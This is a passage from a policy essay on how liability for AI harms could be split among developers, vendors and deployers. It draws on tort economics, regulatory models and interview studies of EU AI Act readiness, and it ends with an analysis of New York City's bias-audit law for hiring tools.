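Ethicists more often start with control and knowledge. Aristotle excused people who acted under compulsion or in ignorance, and it still seems unfair to blame a company for something it could neither foresee nor change. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) finds that nobody in an AI supply chain has full knowledge or full control of the system, as in the hiring example. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) adds that a firm can fine-tune a model without knowing how its developer built it, and the developer may not know what the fine-tuning is for. Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated company that uses the AI mainly responsible, but also hold suppliers accountable for what they contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented.

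Like Colorado's duty to disclose known limitations, this approach can reward a vendor for never testing its tool. Courts can ask what the vendor should have known, but then they have to decide how much testing is enough. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) raises a related worry that, if liability depends on culpability, designers and operators may point to an agent's autonomy to escape it.

Another argument is that whoever profits from a risky activity should bear its losses. Otherwise the activity looks cheaper to companies than it is, and they will do too much of it. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a related legal principle, unjust enrichment, under which courts can make a company give up profits it made unjustly at others' expense. But profit is a poor guide to who can prevent harm, since a reseller might earn most of the money but be unable to change the tool. The argument is more useful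 for deciding who should bear the losses that remain after everyone has taken reasonable care, because neither cost nor control settles that question.

### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote in 1980 about the "problem of many hands": when many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to find anyone to blame for the result. AI supply chains have the same problem.

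Suppose an applicant would have scored 6 points above the cut-off, but four choices each lowered her score by 3 points. The model company trained on text that favours unbroken careers, the vendor set the tool to reward recent experience, the employer asked for "continuous employment", and a recruiter left out the cover letter that explained her gap. She scores 6 points below the cut-off. If any one party had chosen differently, she would still have been 3 points short, so each can truthfully say that its choice did not change the outcome.

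The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that an act shouldn't be judged only by its separate effect, because it can be wrong as part of a set of acts that together harm someone. By this reasoning, all four parties can be blamed, but it doesn't determine how much each should pay. A more practical approach is to assign each party its tasks in advance and hold it responsible for them. The vendor is then responsible for failing to test the tool, even if testing would not have changed the outcome for this particular applicant.

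People may also assign part of the blame to the AI system itself. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) asked mock jurors to divide fault for an incident, first with the AI system included and then without it. For a case about a leaked manuscript, one participant initially assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. Without the AI system, the victim's share rose to 12%, the deployer's to 47% and the user's to 41%. On a $100,000 loss, the victim would recover $88,000 instead of the $90,000 due if the deployer had taken on the AI system's whole share. This is a single participant's answer, but it illustrates how blaming the AI system can cost the victim money.

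### A worked example

Suppose an AI tool has a 10% chance of causing $100,000 in harm. The provider could spend $2,000 on better testing, and the deployer could spend $1,500 on having a person review the tool's decisions. Each precaution halves the chance of harm.

| Who takes care | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Cost of care | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10% | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
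| Provider only | 5% | $5,000 | $2,000 | $7,000 |
| Deployer only | 5% | $5,000 | $1,500 | $6,500 |
| Both | 2.5% | $2,500 | $3,500 | $6,000 |

The total cost is lowest when both the provider and the deployer take care. If the law makes the provider pay for all harm, the provider will spend $2,000 to cut its expected bill by $5,000. The deployer has nothing at stake and spends nothing, so the total is $7,000. Putting all the liability on the deployer, which can avoid harm more cheaply, lowers the total to $6,500, still $500 more than if both took care. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on the economist Steven Shavell's work on accidents to conclude more generally that when several parties can reduce a harm, any party with nothing at stake is likely to underinvest in doing so.

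Splitting the bill equally doesn't help, even though it looks fairer, because each company would pay the full cost of its own care and receive only half the benefit. Once the provider has done its testing, a review by the deployer would cut the expected harm from $5,000 to $2,500. The deployer's half of that saving is $1,250, less than the $1,500 it would spend on the review. The provider has even less reason to act if the deployer is already careful. So one company takes care and the other relies on it, and the total is again $7,000 or $6,500, unless each wrongly expects the other to act and neither does.

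No other fixed split works either. For both to take care, the provider would have to bear at least 80% of the liability and the deployer at least 60%, which adds up to 140%.

In *Least-Cost Avoidance*, Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007) call this kind of problem the "tragedy of common safety", because each party's care also lowers the other's expected liability. They point out that the cheapest-avoider rule is meant for accidents that either party could prevent and only one should. Feldman and Frost's *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort Liability Rules* analyses such a case, in which one party's precaution removes the risk entirely. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa show that the rule can fail even there if the parties don't know each other's costs, since neither can tell in advance whom a court would hold responsible.

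### Two repairs

One solution is a fault standard, under which the provider pays for the harm only if it skipped the testing, and the deployer pays otherwise. Skipping the testing would expose the provider to an expected bill of at least $5,000, so it spends the $2,000. The deployer then expects to pay for any harm that still occurs, so it spends $1,500 on a review that saves it $2,500. With both taking care, the total cost falls to $6,000.

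Guerra, Parisi and Pi propose the reverse rule in *Liability for robots II*: operators and victims pay for accidents caused by their own negligence, and manufacturers pay for the rest. In the example, this rule also leads both companies to take care, but the vendor bears the last $2,500 of expected harm and so has a reason to look for improvements that no court would demand. Guerra and colleagues want manufacturers to bear this remaining harm so that they invest in safer robots. The same reasoning seems strong for a vendor with hundreds of customers, but it is weaker when most of the harm comes from how a particular employer sets its cut-off.

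A fault standard works only if a court can say what care it expected and find out whether the company took it. Dividing liability by relative fault, as Colorado will, requires the same. Without agreed technical standards for AI testing, a provider could win or lose a lawsuit regardless of how careful it was.

The other solution is a contract between the two companies. Suppose the law leaves all liability with the deployer, which already reviews decisions and expects to pay $6,500 in all. Testing by the provider would save the deployer another $2,500 and cost the provider $2,000. If the deployer pays the provider $2,200 to test, both companies gain. This is an example of the Coase theorem, which Shavell (2000) illustrates in *Economic Analysis of Law* with a neighbour who pays a factory to install pollution scrubbers.

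The provider could, however, take the $2,200 and skip the tests. At that price, the deal makes sense for the deployer only if it is at least 88% sure the provider will run them. If the deployer can't check, it may well refuse, and the total stays at $6,500. The economic case for disclosure is that customers won't pay for care they can't verify.

Checking also costs money. The provider's testing is worth $500 more than it costs, so the price of a $600 audit for a single customer would exceed that gain. If a hundred customers share the audit report, it costs each of them $6. The written agreements that Article 25 requires could give customers access to such reports. Disclosure can also help when nobody pays for extra care. Shavell gives the example of a house buyer who learns that the basement leaks and keeps valuables elsewhere.

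### Models of a general developer and a specialist

The worked example takes the costs and benefits of care as given. More elaborate models also cover how companies share revenue and respond to one another. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) describes a "generalist" that develops a general-purpose model and a "specialist" that adapts it for a particular market, much like the model company and the vendor in the hiring example. They first agree how to share the revenue. The generalist then invests in the model's performance, and the specialist decides whether to improve it further, sell it as it is or stay out of the market. They can reach a deal even if one faces much higher costs, partly because the specialist can stay out. The analysis assumes that all the companies know one another's costs, and it leaves out harm.

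Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, add safety and a regulator. In their model, safer products earn more revenue, but each improvement in safety costs more than the last. The regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company or for both.

Surprisingly, a weak safety minimum that applies only to the specialist can make the product less safe. Suppose that, in the simplest case, the companies always share revenue equally. Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 units of safety, so the product reaches 0.5. If the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, the generalist can invest nothing, because the specialist must make up the whole difference or leave the market. The generalist's profit then rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, the specialist's falls almost to zero, and the product reaches only 0.49.

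A drop of 0.01 is small, but under the same assumptions a minimum just above 0.375 would reduce safety by a quarter. A minimum of 0.5 or more could not reduce safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in the safety-only version of their model, every fixed split that gives both companies a share has some weak minimum that reduces safety.

Regulating both companies can work much better. If the generalist must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the final product 1.0, safety doubles and each company's profit rises by a third. Without regulation, each company pays for all its own safety work but receives only half the resulting revenue, the same problem as splitting liability equally. Under the rule, each company can count on the other to do its share of the safety work.

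In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) reaches a different conclusion about weak regulation. The model has one provider and several competing downstream firms, which bargain over access fees after the provider has invested in safety. Downstream firms cut their own safety investment when the provider invests more, but never by enough to reduce overall safety. A minimum standard for downstream firms therefore never makes AI less safe, though a very strict one could make it unprofitable. The provider may still invest too little, because the fees don't fully reward it for the benefits its safety work brings to other firms. Making the provider liable for accidents has less effect than one might expect, because the provider can pass much of the cost on through its fees.

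Whether a weak rule is predicted to backfire thus depends on modelling choices, and neither paper tests its model on real companies. This matters for the EU, which imposes detailed safety requirements on the vendor of a hiring tool but mainly documentation duties on most model companies. That resembles the arrangement that can backfire, though only if the safety requirements are weaker than what the market would produce without them.

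For the hiring tool, this last condition seems unlikely to hold. In both models, companies invest in safety because it earns revenue or avoids costs. An employer may not pay extra for a tool that treats rejected applicants fairly. If fairness earns the vendor nothing, the vendor has little voluntary effort for a weak rule to undermine. Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers, and neither model covers catastrophic risks well.

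### Responsibility by layers of intent

In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) bases responsibility on how people build machine-learning systems. Before training begins, somebody must choose what the system should optimise. Other people then select data, decide where to use the system, give it instructions and monitor the results. Hilbert treats the output as the product of all these choices, even if nobody wanted that particular result.

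| Layer | Who mainly decides | A choice in the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Investors and developers | Reward agreement with past recruiters |
| Training and alignment | Developer | Train on the CVs of people hired earlier |
| Deployment | Provider and deployer | Reject everyone below a cut-off |
| Use | User | Ask for candidates with "continuous" experience |
| Duty of care | User and operator | Check who keeps failing, and correct the problem |

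A party bears more responsibility the more specific its intention and the more foreseeable the harm. Hilbert compares this to making dice. Someone who makes a die with the same number on every face knows what number it will show, whereas the maker of an ordinary die chooses only the odds. Similarly, a model developer chooses the process that makes some answers more likely than others, but not each answer. For each layer, a court would ask whether the choice was that party's, whether it caused a foreseeable harm, and what share of the loss the party should bear.

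Hilbert's example of a US health-care algorithm is a good reply to a company that blames the machine. The algorithm used patients' past costs as a stand-in for their medical needs, so Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same help. Somebody chose that stand-in, even if nobody intended to discriminate. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) also trace fault to developers' design choices, but they would generally limit a developer's liability when a user deliberately gets around sound safeguards.

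However, this uses "intention" broadly. A vendor that rewards a system for agreeing with past recruiters intends that agreement but doesn't intend to reject parents returning to work. If the vendor is to blame, it is because it should have foreseen that result, which is ordinary negligence. The layers help identify whose conduct a court should examine, but not what percentage of the responsibility each party bears.

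Hilbert accepts that how to divide the loss among many suppliers remains unresolved. One of his suggestions comes from US pollution law, where each contributor is liable and it is up to that contributor to show that its share should be smaller. He also suggests pooled funds, like those for vaccine injuries and nuclear accidents, which could pay victims without a long argument about causes. But if a company's contribution doesn't depend on how careful it is, the fund has the same flaw as an equal split.

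### Unequal, insolvent and absent parties

In simple theory, a provider with more bargaining power charges more for testing but still does it. In the contract example, a powerful provider would charge nearly $2,500. But real deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than developers, as Reed and colleagues note, and a small employer may have to accept standard terms that don't offer testing at any price. The formal models give different results for how bargaining power affects safety. In Tsoy's model, a provider with more bargaining power generally invests more because it keeps more of the gain. In Laufer and colleagues' model, a larger revenue share for the generalist widens the range of weak rules that backfire.

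Insolvency undermines liability more directly. As Shavell points out, a monetary penalty cannot exceed what a violator owns. Suppose the provider is liable for all harm but has only $30,000. Without testing, it would expect to pay $3,000 in damages. Testing would cost $2,000 and halve that amount, saving only $1,500, so the provider wouldn't test. A fine for skipping the tests could still work, because it can be much smaller than the damages. If an inspector caught one violation in three, a fine of $7,500 would cost the provider $2,500 on average, enough to make testing worthwhile. Compulsory insurance could also help if insurers charged careless companies more.

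*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues for placing AI agents inside special companies with limited liability, partly because liability deters nobody when preventing a harm was not feasible. This is reasonable for unforeseeable harm, but where the owner could have prevented the harm, a company with few assets creates the same problem as the provider with $30,000. The paper leaves open whether owners should bear more of the liability.

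Harm to people outside the contract is the hardest case. A rejected applicant can't bargain with the vendor over testing, and probably doesn't know that the tool made a mistake. The two companies' contract will protect her only as far as the law makes at least one of them pay for harming her. In the worked example, the companies would agree to full care only if at least 80% of the expected harm led to compensation. Between 30% and 80%, only the deployer's review would be worth paying for. Below 30%, taking no care would be cheapest for the two companies together.

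Shavell's view of liability fits this case only partly. He argues that its main benefit is preventing accidents, because insurance compensates victims more cheaply. By his account, delivering a dollar to a victim through the courts adds more than a dollar in costs. But an applicant can hardly insure herself against an unfair rejection, so compensation matters more here than it does for car accidents. Lawsuits will also do little to prevent mistakes that applicants never discover. A regulator can fine a vendor for skipping its tests even if no one has complained, but it must carry out enough inspections to make the threat credible.

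## What interviews and surveys find inside organisations

In theory, a vendor has little reason to prevent harm that its customers don't pay to avoid and no inspector looks for. Surveys and interviews show what organisations do despite this weak incentive. Nearly all of this evidence comes from people describing their own workplaces. It can show how organisations are preparing for the EU's duties on high-risk AI systems, but not whether they will comply.

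### How many have a policy or an inventory

Most organisations seem to have begun working on AI governance, but few have finished even the early steps. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) reports that 90% of respondents, who work in IT audit, security, privacy and related fields, believe employees in their organisation use AI. It also reports that only 38% of organisations had a formal, comprehensive AI policy, up from 28% in 2025, while 30% had a limited policy and 25% had none.

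The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), which the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) produced with the software company Credo AI, gives a more encouraging figure: 77% of organisations were working on AI governance. That figure could include organisations that had only begun discussing it as well as those with complete programmes. Treasury & Risk (2025) reported that 49% of participants in the same research said their organisation lacked understanding of its obligations.

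An inventory is a better test, because an organisation can't assess systems it doesn't know it has. Transcend, which sells privacy software, describes a 2026 IAPP survey in which fewer than one in five respondents said their organisation had a complete, maintained inventory of the AI systems with access to customer data. Nearly two-thirds were still building one.

These figures don't show how many organisations give each system a named owner or assess it before launch. They probably also overstate what the average organisation does. ISACA polled specialists, so its 38% may be further from the truth than the two percentage points or so expected with a random sample of 3,400. IAPP sent the survey for its *Organizational Digital Governance Report* (2025) to its own members. Organisations that employ such people probably do more than those that don't. On the other hand, Credo AI and Transcend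 help to publicise these gaps and sell software for closing them.

### What providers and deployers of high-risk systems assess

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) asked people who build and use AI systems what they do in practice. *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence*, which FRA published in December 2025, draws on 38 interviews held between summer 2024 and early 2025 that focused on systems in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Eleven interviewees came from providers, ten from deployers and five from organisations that were both. The other twelve were experts, such as academics and staff of human rights bodies.

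| Area | Interviews | One of the systems discussed | What respondents overlooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asylum | 10 | Language analysis to establish where an applicant comes from | Two providers saw no risk to the right to asylum |
| Education | 6 | Software that assesses young children's reading | Nobody mentioned the right to education |
| Employment | 7 | A search engine that ranks or shortlists applicants | Nobody mentioned the right to engage in work |
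| Law enforcement | 6 | Predictions of whether prisoners will reoffend or turn violent | Nobody mentioned the presumption of innocence |
| Public benefits | 9 | Health classifications for social insurance claims | Nobody mentioned the right to social security |

FRA concluded that none of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They looked mainly at data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks. More of them considered discrimination than in the agency's 2020 study, but they did so case by case. When they identified a risk, they relied heavily on a person checking the output.

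The last column of the table needs some care because the interviews partly measured legal vocabulary. Several respondents said that their reading software could misjudge a child, but an engineer may worry a great deal about placing a child in the wrong reading group without calling it a risk to the right to education. Informal work can also be valuable. One employment provider held quarterly meetings to question the assumptions behind its test data, but never called this risk management.

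FRA's finding of "none" is also based on only 26 practitioners, who weren't a random sample and some of whom described the same system. Even if 26 randomly chosen organisations all lacked a structured assessment, as many as 11% of all organisations could still have one. One education provider said it did analyse risks with a structured method, aligned with data protection law and the AI Act, but the agency evidently did not think this covered fundamental rights. An expert whose firm assesses AI systems said many clients asked for rights checks that no law required, so some organisations outside the sample do this work.

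Few providers and deployers looked beyond privacy and discrimination. They had a partial excuse, since the AI Act's high-risk duties did not yet apply and the EU had not published a template for the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). But the missing template doesn't explain their narrow focus, because data protection law had required many of them to consider people's rights and freedoms since 2018.

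The employment interviews show why even a willing vendor may struggle to test for discrimination. One provider wanted to check whether its tool treated ethnic groups differently, but CVs seldom state ethnicity, so it used nationality instead. That check would miss discrimination against citizens who belong to an ethnic minority. Another respondent called it a paradox that a company needs sensitive data to prove it doesn't discriminate. The Act will let providers process such data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions.

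Deployers often told the people affected very little. Two deployers that used AI to search for information about asylum seekers' home countries said they did not inform applicants. A school system's letter to parents described the AI's analyses of their children's reading as "completely objective", and parents had no formal way to complain about the results. Government agencies could also fail to give each other feedback. One asylum deployer used AI to find security-related statements in interviews and sent reports to the security authorities, but never heard back, so it couldn't learn whether the system was flagging the right people.

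### Disagreement about which systems are high-risk

Some people who discussed the same system with FRA disagreed about whether it was high-risk. Others gave reasons with no basis in the Act. One said a system was not high-risk because it processed no personal data, and another said safeguards had already removed the risk. The second argument is backwards, because the classification determines which safeguards the law requires.

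A provider of reading software thought its product was exempt because it performed a narrow procedural task within a larger system. This seems doubtful, since software that rates a child's reading ability probably profiles the child, and systems that profile people don't qualify for the exemption. Another respondent, who worked on a system that helps to decide social insurance claims, couldn't tell whether it was exempt. An official makes the decision, but may in practice just accept what the AI suggests.

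The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 answer some of these questions, so interviewees might agree more often today. But if colleagues who know a system well can't agree on its category, a regulator will need to check a sample of the exemptions providers claim rather than just count them.

### Lessons from privacy assessments

Data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) have been compulsory in the EU for high-risk processing since 2018, so they may show how FRIAs will work once organisations are used to them. *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra, 2026) draws on interviews with 26 professionals from 17 countries, conducted between February and April 2025. Most were data protection officers, lawyers, consultants or privacy engineers, and 19 were based in Europe. The researchers recruited them through professional networks and referrals.

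Participants disagreed about who should do the assessment. Legally, the organisation that controls the data is responsible, and the data protection officer advises. One Swedish specialist said that the business side often lacks the knowledge, so the officer ends up supporting or even leading the assessment. A US privacy engineer usually saw a single employee fill in the form, occasionally asking other teams for facts. Shrinking privacy teams make this harder to change. ISACA (2026) separately surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals and found that the median team had shrunk from eight people to five in a year.

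The people whose data is used rarely take part. Of the 21 participants who discussed involving them, eleven said it happened rarely or never, and five said they did involve them. Some cited cost or confidentiality, and one said clients saw no reason for it. For the hiring tool, this would mean nobody asks parents returning to work about career gaps.

Five participants said that organisations mostly treat the assessment as an afterthought. By then the design is hard to change, and the assessment mainly records decisions that others have already made. Participants named many other obstacles:

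| Obstacle | Participants who raised it (of 26) |
|---|---|
| Organisational and cultural problems | 23 |
| Coordinating and communicating with the people involved | 14 |
| Assessing risks and carrying out the safeguards | 13 |
| Colleagues see the assessment as a burden | 9 |
| Weak enforcement by data protection authorities | 7 |
| No formal method or guidance | 7 |
| Gaps in knowledge | 5 |
| The time it takes | 5 |
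| Starting too late | 3 |

The first row includes limited resources, resistance from colleagues and a tendency to assess risks to the organisation rather than to the people whose data it uses. The counts are only a rough guide because they come from open conversations in which people raised whatever came to mind. For example, "Starting too late" has a count of three, although five people described late starts elsewhere in their interviews.

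Legal requirements did not produce a common method either. Fourteen participants used methods that they or their organisations had developed, and Excel was among the most common tools. Twelve had no explicit criteria for deciding whether a finished assessment was good enough. Some checked afterwards that colleagues had put the safeguards in place, but others had no way to check. One Brazilian organisation let projects go ahead while staff were still working on the safeguards, and accepted the risk in the meantime.

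The EU AI Act is already changing this work a little. Sixteen participants expected new rules such as the Act to influence how they carry out DPIAs, while a few expected no change because data protection law already covers high-risk uses of new technology. Five had carried out a FRIA before it was compulsory. This is consistent with FRA's finding, since privacy specialists who advise many organisations are more likely to have come across one that acted before the law required it.

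Several participants wanted to extend the DPIA to cover the FRIA, which would save money and reduce what one called "assessment fatigue". IAPP also describes adding AI questions to existing privacy paperwork as a common approach. This is sensible, but an assessment that privacy staff build on a privacy form may still be mostly about privacy, the habit FRA criticised. The form would need separate questions about, for example, who loses the chance of a job.

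### What buyers ask of vendors

A deployer may find a problem while carrying out an assessment but be unable to fix it. One researcher interviewed by Wairimu and colleagues described this as a power imbalance, because the deployer must carry out the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) but a more powerful provider controls the system.

The assessments that vendors give buyers vary widely. According to an Italian privacy lawyer, very large vendors supply their own versions of a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which save customers time because they can reuse much of the information in their own. A data protection specialist in Turkey who asked vendors for their assessments sometimes received comprehensive ones and sometimes ones too thin to accept. A US consultant believed that vendors often keep their assessments vague on purpose, so that customers can't hold them to anything.

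Some buyers do more than ask for a document. One participant's procurement department must send suppliers a questionnaire about privacy controls before it buys anything. An adviser in the Netherlands writes "umbrella" assessments of cloud services, which identify risks common to many customers and give them a basis for negotiating with the supplier. The adviser also described using an institution's bargaining power to win audit rights, so that independent auditors could check, for instance, whether the supplier deletes data on time. This arrangement is close to the shared audit recommended in economic theory, and it would suit a group of councils or hospitals better than a single small employer.

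Customers described in the FRA interviews differed in how much attention they paid to fundamental rights. One deployer of reading software realised that the software might underrate children who speak another language at home, because they don't know certain words or references. It asked the provider to change the texts and add a way to register these children as second-language learners. A respondent from another provider said the company had not written internal guidelines because customers had shown too little interest in fundamental rights. If most customers are like that, they will complain to the vendor of a CV tool about slow software long before they raise how the tool treats career gaps.

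This evidence comes from only a few people on each side, and most of it concerns privacy, where buyers have had years of legal pressure to ask questions. An employer that wants to know how a hiring tool treats particular groups may well get less information. The Act will require instructions for use, which should at least give buyers something definite to ask for.

### The hours one company spent

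In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) followed a start-up that makes AI software for training and supporting industrial workers. The company has about ten people in development and related roles. Its products are not high-risk under the EU AI Act, but its managers wanted to prepare in case future ones are. It already held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but certification alone had not made its developers aware of what the Act requires of a product.

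Jarvers, who is also the company's AI governance officer, first condensed the relevant articles of the Act into 14 requirements. In November 2025, eight staff (three AI engineers, four other developers and a product owner) met for 90 minutes. They worked in small groups to record what the company already did about each requirement and suggest what else it could do. The whole group then placed the suggestions on a chart of impact against effort. The study tracked three of the resulting tasks over the next eight weeks.

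| Task | Hours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Check that users know the chatbot is AI | About 2 | The product already complied, so staff only wrote up the check |
| Draw diagrams of the system's architecture | About 8 | Covers part of the technical documentation |
| Install a system that logs what the AI does | About 32 | Meets much of the logging requirement, but can't identify individual users |

The chatbot's name referred to a well-known chatbot, an AI icon appeared beside it, and an opening message warned that AI can make mistakes. The check was quick because designers had already done this work for other reasons. The diagrams took longer because the governance officer had to interview three developers to learn how the software fitted together. Logging took longest because it required installing new software on the company's own servers, and a technical problem took up much of the first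 day. The chief technology officer then allowed only one more day because a delay might have made the company miss a customer's deadline.

The three tasks took about 42 hours and the workshop another 12, but these figures are a poor basis for estimating how long all 14 requirements would take. Two of the three tasks left work unfinished, and the total omits the governance officer's preparation and the time needed to keep the documents up to date. The team also didn't have to carry out a conformity assessment. Of the three duties, only the one on chatbots applies to the company's current products.

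Staff were happiest with requirements that helped users or themselves. They rated technical documentation, data governance and formal risk management as low impact and high effort, a corner of the chart labelled "Money Pit". Developers felt that they already dealt with risks when they debugged, tested and reviewed code. That is probably true of faults that customers complain about, but less likely to be true of the hiring tool's treatment of career gaps, which customers may never notice. Formal risk assessment matters most for harms to people who aren't customers, which a developer's ordinary routine is least likely to reveal.

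Some participants left with a better opinion of the rules, and one had begun to see governance "less like a necessary evil". But the questionnaires asked for their names and went to a colleague whose job was to promote governance, so participants were likely to answer politely. Seven of the eight still agreed afterwards that governance competes with product improvements for time and resources, which is more informative than the favourable comments. The hours are more reliable than the opinions, though they come from a single small company that had volunteered for the exercise.

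### Box-ticking, and assessments that change something

Critics of impact assessments say that organisations fill in the form and carry on as before, and plenty of interview evidence supports them. A consultant in Belgium told Wairimu and colleagues that finished assessments are set aside and eventually forgotten. About half of the interviewees who discussed the depth of assessments used or had seen a lightweight version, and some compared it to ticking boxes. A deployer of an employment system told FRA that it had measured the system's bias by gender and age, which raised awareness but led to no new processes, measures or policies.

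The deployer in that last case had got past most of the usual obstacles. It had the data, ran the test and discussed the results, but it seems to have had no rule about what to do next. An employer could avoid this by deciding in advance, for example, that recruiters will read all rejected CVs with career gaps if more than 5% of them fail because of the gap.

There are also counterexamples. Engineers at the start-up can now use the logging system to trace exactly what happened when a customer reports an error. Previously, they had to rely on the customer's description, which was often incomplete. The deployer of reading software asked for changes that would help children who speak another language at home. Two privacy specialists said they would block or stop a project if the risks were too high.

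Each example has a weakness as evidence that assessment works. In Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos's study, the start-up's developers already wanted better logs for debugging, so the legal requirement shaped work that they might have done anyway. FRA does not report whether the provider changed the reading software. The two specialists described their general practice but gave no example of a project they had stopped.

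The cases suggest when an assessment can succeed. The logging requirement matched something developers wanted, and the reading software's deployer could name a specific group of children and a specific change. An assessment lacks both advantages when it starts after the design is fixed, is left to one overworked employee and ends in a score out of 25.

How often assessments change a product remains unknown. Wairimu and colleagues included a question in their interview guide about whether an assessment had led to changes in the system or its specifications, but they do not report a count of the answers. A company that keeps dated versions of both its assessments and its software could easily count such changes by checking which safeguards appeared only after someone had identified the risk.

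## What checks of New York City's hiring law found

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the results of bias audits, so outsiders can look for the audits themselves instead of relying on people's accounts of their own workplaces. A bias audit tests whether a hiring tool selects or scores demographic groups at different rates. In the more than three years since the city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, outsiders have found few audits, and many of those have serious faults.

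### What the law requires

Under New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), an employer may screen applicants or candidates for promotion with an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website. The auditor can't work for the employer or vendor, have a financial interest in either, or have helped build the tool.

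The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of official answers to common questions, makes employers, not vendors, responsible for the audit. A vendor may commission one for its customers to use, but if the vendor doesn't, the employer is the one breaking the law.

Employers must notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them, and must say which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. A general notice on the careers page is enough. The notice must explain how to ask for an alternative selection process, such as having a person read the CV, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

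A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones between $500 and $1,500. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so a full year could cost between about $182,000 and $546,500, plus any penalties for missing notices. Local Law 144 sets no limit on how bad audit results can be, so an employer that publishes terrible results still complies, though it may have broken discrimination law.

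### Who decides whether a tool is covered

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits this to three situations:

- The employer relies on the tool's output alone.
- The output is one of several criteria and counts for more than any other.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached by other means, including human judgement.

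The employer in the hiring example is covered because it automatically rejects everyone outside the top 100. Suppose recruiters instead combined the tool's score with experience and education. The law would still apply if the score counted for 40% and the other two for 30% each. It would not apply if all three counted equally, even though the software and most of the rejections might be the same.

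Few employers can say exactly how much weight their recruiters give a tool's score, and those that can are free to change that weight. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, point out that an applicant could be assessed by the same tool at two employers and be protected by an audit at only one. An employer that decides it isn't covered by the law doesn't have to tell anyone.

### What an impact ratio measures

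The main figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.40 divided by 0.50, or 0.8. Auditors calculate it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. They don't have to test for age or disability.

Federal guidelines generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method puts a group at a disadvantage. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and a court can find discrimination when the ratio is above 0.8 or find none when it is below. The rule rests on a wider doctrine that a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful because of its effects. That doctrine is under political pressure. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026),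 a former chair of the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, accuses the Trump administration of attacking it.

The ratio is unreliable for small groups. In the city's example audit, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives them a ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. The auditor could also leave these women out, because the rules allow auditors to exclude any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

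A good ratio can also hide a real problem. In the hiring example, the tool makes about three people with career gaps lose their chance of an interview at each vacancy. Suppose half of the 400 applicants are women, and 50 women and 50 men would pass if the tool ignored gaps. If all three people who lose out are women and men take their places, the tool selects 47 women and 53 men. The ratio is 0.89, comfortably above four-fifths, even though 120 women a year lose an interview.

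The audit might reveal even less if the auditor treats the tool as one that scores applicants rather than selects them. For scoring tools, the city's rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 100 of the 200 women and 100 of the 200 men do so, which gives a ratio of 1.00. If the employer's recruiters read only the top 100 CVs, and 65 of those come from men and 35 from women, the ratio for CVs read is 0.54, but the audit would still report 1.00.

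### How pooling can hide a problem

An auditor may combine data from several employers that use the same tool. This can conceal a large disparity at one of them, as a hypothetical example shows.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 100 of 500 (20%) | 70 of 500 (14%) | 0.70 (women) |
| Employer B | 250 of 500 (50%) | 260 of 500 (52%) | 0.96 (men) |
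| Pooled | 350 of 1,000 (35%) | 330 of 1,000 (33%) | 0.94 (women) |

Employer A could publish the 0.94 even though its own figures fall well short of four-fifths. If its tool treated men and women alike, a gap that large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

The city's rules allow this if the employer has given the auditor its own data or has never used the tool before. Employer A meets the first condition by handing over its data, even though it has enough for an audit of its own. One of the examples in the rules describes such an employer. The rules set no minimum share for each employer's data and don't require the employers to be hiring for similar jobs.

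Pooling employers' data can also produce a disparity that none of the employers has on its own. Suppose one employer selects 10% of its male applicants and 10% of its female applicants, and another selects 50% of each. If 900 of the first employer's 1,000 applicants are women and 900 of the second's 1,000 are men, the pooled ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.30.

A shared audit saves money and helps small firms that have too few applicants to get a meaningful result of their own. But an auditor that holds an employer's data could easily report that employer's impact ratio next to the pooled one, and the city could require this whenever the employer has enough applicants.

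### A search of 391 employers

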